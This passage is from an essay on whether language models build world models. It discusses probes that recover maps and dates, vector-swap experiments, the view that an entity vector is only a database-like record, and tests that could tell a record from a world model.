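P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

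P(i, j) is how often the words occur together, P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies, and C is a function that falls as the distance grows. For months, this means January and February occur together about as often as June and July, and more often than January and July. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors trained on such statistics place the months in a circle, with coordinates given by the sine and cosine of an angle set by position in the year. Similar waves across a map or a timeline allow a linear probe to recover coordinates and dates.

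They found these shapes in word vectors and in large language models. The months still formed a circle after they removed every sentence in which two months occur together, because many other words also vary with the time of year. A model that learns only word statistics can therefore still contain a map. People write about a world with a geography, and a network that compresses their text can learn some of its layout.

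The "learned" condition is harder to satisfy. Li and colleagues say that showing Gurnee and Tegmark found a learned world model would take more work, because simple co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough one. This matters if the claim is that the network worked out something its training text did not already give in simple form, but it matters less if the question is whether the network uses a map, however it got one.

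In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited city vectors in two models with fewer than two billion parameters. Edits that brought a probe's predicted coordinates closer to the truth made the models better at naming the city's country, and edits in the other direction made them worse. The test was about countries, so it doesn't show whether the models use position or only country membership.

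### The case that the vector is a record

A database can have a row for France with columns for capital, currency, language and continent, and many queries can read that row. Redirecting those queries to China's row changes all the answers, as in the France swap, while overwriting one cell changes only one answer. Yet few people would say that the database models France. On this view, fan-out shows only that a network stores information efficiently.

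Li and colleagues discuss a related case, a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. But their definition does not obviously exclude the database row. The tic-tac-toe table goes straight from input to output, whereas the database has an intermediate state, the row it has fetched. The values in the row are easy to read, the name "France" does not contain them, and the answer to one query does not reveal the answers to other queries. Changing a value also changes an answer. So we must either count the row as a very small world model or add a requirement to the definition.

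Compared with a plain database, a world model would most obviously add structure between the cells and between the rows. A plain database can list Japan as the country of Paris and Europe as its continent, and its rows for neighbouring countries need not be similar. Entity vectors do have some of this structure, since nearby places and people from the same period tend to have similar vectors. A network can use that similarity to make a reasonable guess about a village it has seen only once, which a plain database can't do for an empty cell.

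For many facts, though, a record may be all there is to learn. Even a perfect model of which athlete plays which sport would have to list the answers. The record view is therefore most plausible for arbitrary facts about people and least plausible for geography and dates, where the facts constrain each other.

### The case for a matter of degree

A yes-or-no answer loses information if networks can have some properties of a world model without others. The taxi model trained on random walks distinguished places almost perfectly but recognised equivalent routes only half the time. Li and colleagues point to Othello networks that represent the board but still use brittle rules for many predictions, and say that a world model may explain only part of a system's behaviour.

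*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about spatial reasoning. Its probes recovered spatial variables with an R² of at most 0.37–0.40, and replacing vectors in the middle layers reliably changed the models' answers. But the representations were short-lived and differed between tasks about relations, orientation and coordinates. The paper calls this "conditional and partial" encoding. In the France result, by contrast, one change affected four kinds of question.

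Whether a representation counts as a world model is a matter of degree, and a score for that degree is more useful than a yes-or-no label if it predicts what a model will do in new situations. In the taxi experiment, the model with the better scores handled detours much better. In Othello, models that scored higher on the tests of state also learned new tasks about the board more easily.

### The bag-of-heuristics objection

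The additive account of recall, in which the outputs of heads that ignore the subject or the question sum to the right answer, seems to support a lower score. Recall of this kind looks like a bag of heuristics, a collection of narrow rules with no shared state. The orbit model is a reason for caution, because it also made excellent predictions with no single law behind them.

The reply is that crude readers can still read from a shared state, as several of Pythia's heads do. A bag of heuristics with no shared state would have no single place where one change could alter many answers.

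This reply only partly succeeds because, even if it is right about the state, the steps that use the state may be heuristics. The Othello result also suggests that a network may keep only the distinctions it needs for its usual predictions. Linear maps read athletes' sports well and their fathers badly, as expected if text about athletes mentions their sport far more often than their father. Entity vectors may therefore describe what people write about most, and merge entities that text rarely distinguishes.

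### What fan-out adds, and what it leaves untested

Fan-out gives evidence that a successful probe alone does not: that the model uses the information, and that several computations use the same copy. The causal condition in the formal definition requires only one aspect of the output to depend on the state, and the France swap met it for four.

A database row would also pass, so evidence that goes beyond a record has to come from other tests. One is whether attributes constrain each other. The France swap doesn't test this, because it replaced the whole identity. Changing only the country of Paris to Japan would test it if researchers counted a matching change of continent as a success. RAVEL counts such a change as an error. The test should also include changes that shouldn't affect other attributes, such as moving Paris to Germany, which should leave its continent and currency the same.

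Another question is whether the model updates its state when the text reports a change. In swaps, researchers change the vector from outside, but a model that maintains a state should revise it from the text. Suppose a story says that France has moved its government to Lyon, and later mentions France again. When asked for the capital, the model might copy "Lyon" from the earlier sentence. If it has updated its representation of France, it should also place the president's office and the foreign embassies in Lyon without being told. The experiments with years show that earlier text can alter the vector at a name, but they tested one answer at a time.

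It is also unclear whether new questions can use the state. In the experiments with invented biographies, models that learned to answer questions about some people could then answer them about others, so a new question format can retrieve stored attributes. But those questions only covered facts stated in the biographies. Vafa and colleagues' second method would test questions that go beyond stated facts. Researchers could invent a label for countries that use the euro and have a coast, train a model on the label for a dozen countries, and test it on the rest. If the model extended the label correctly, they could then swap one country's vector for another's and see whether the label changed along with the capital and the currency.
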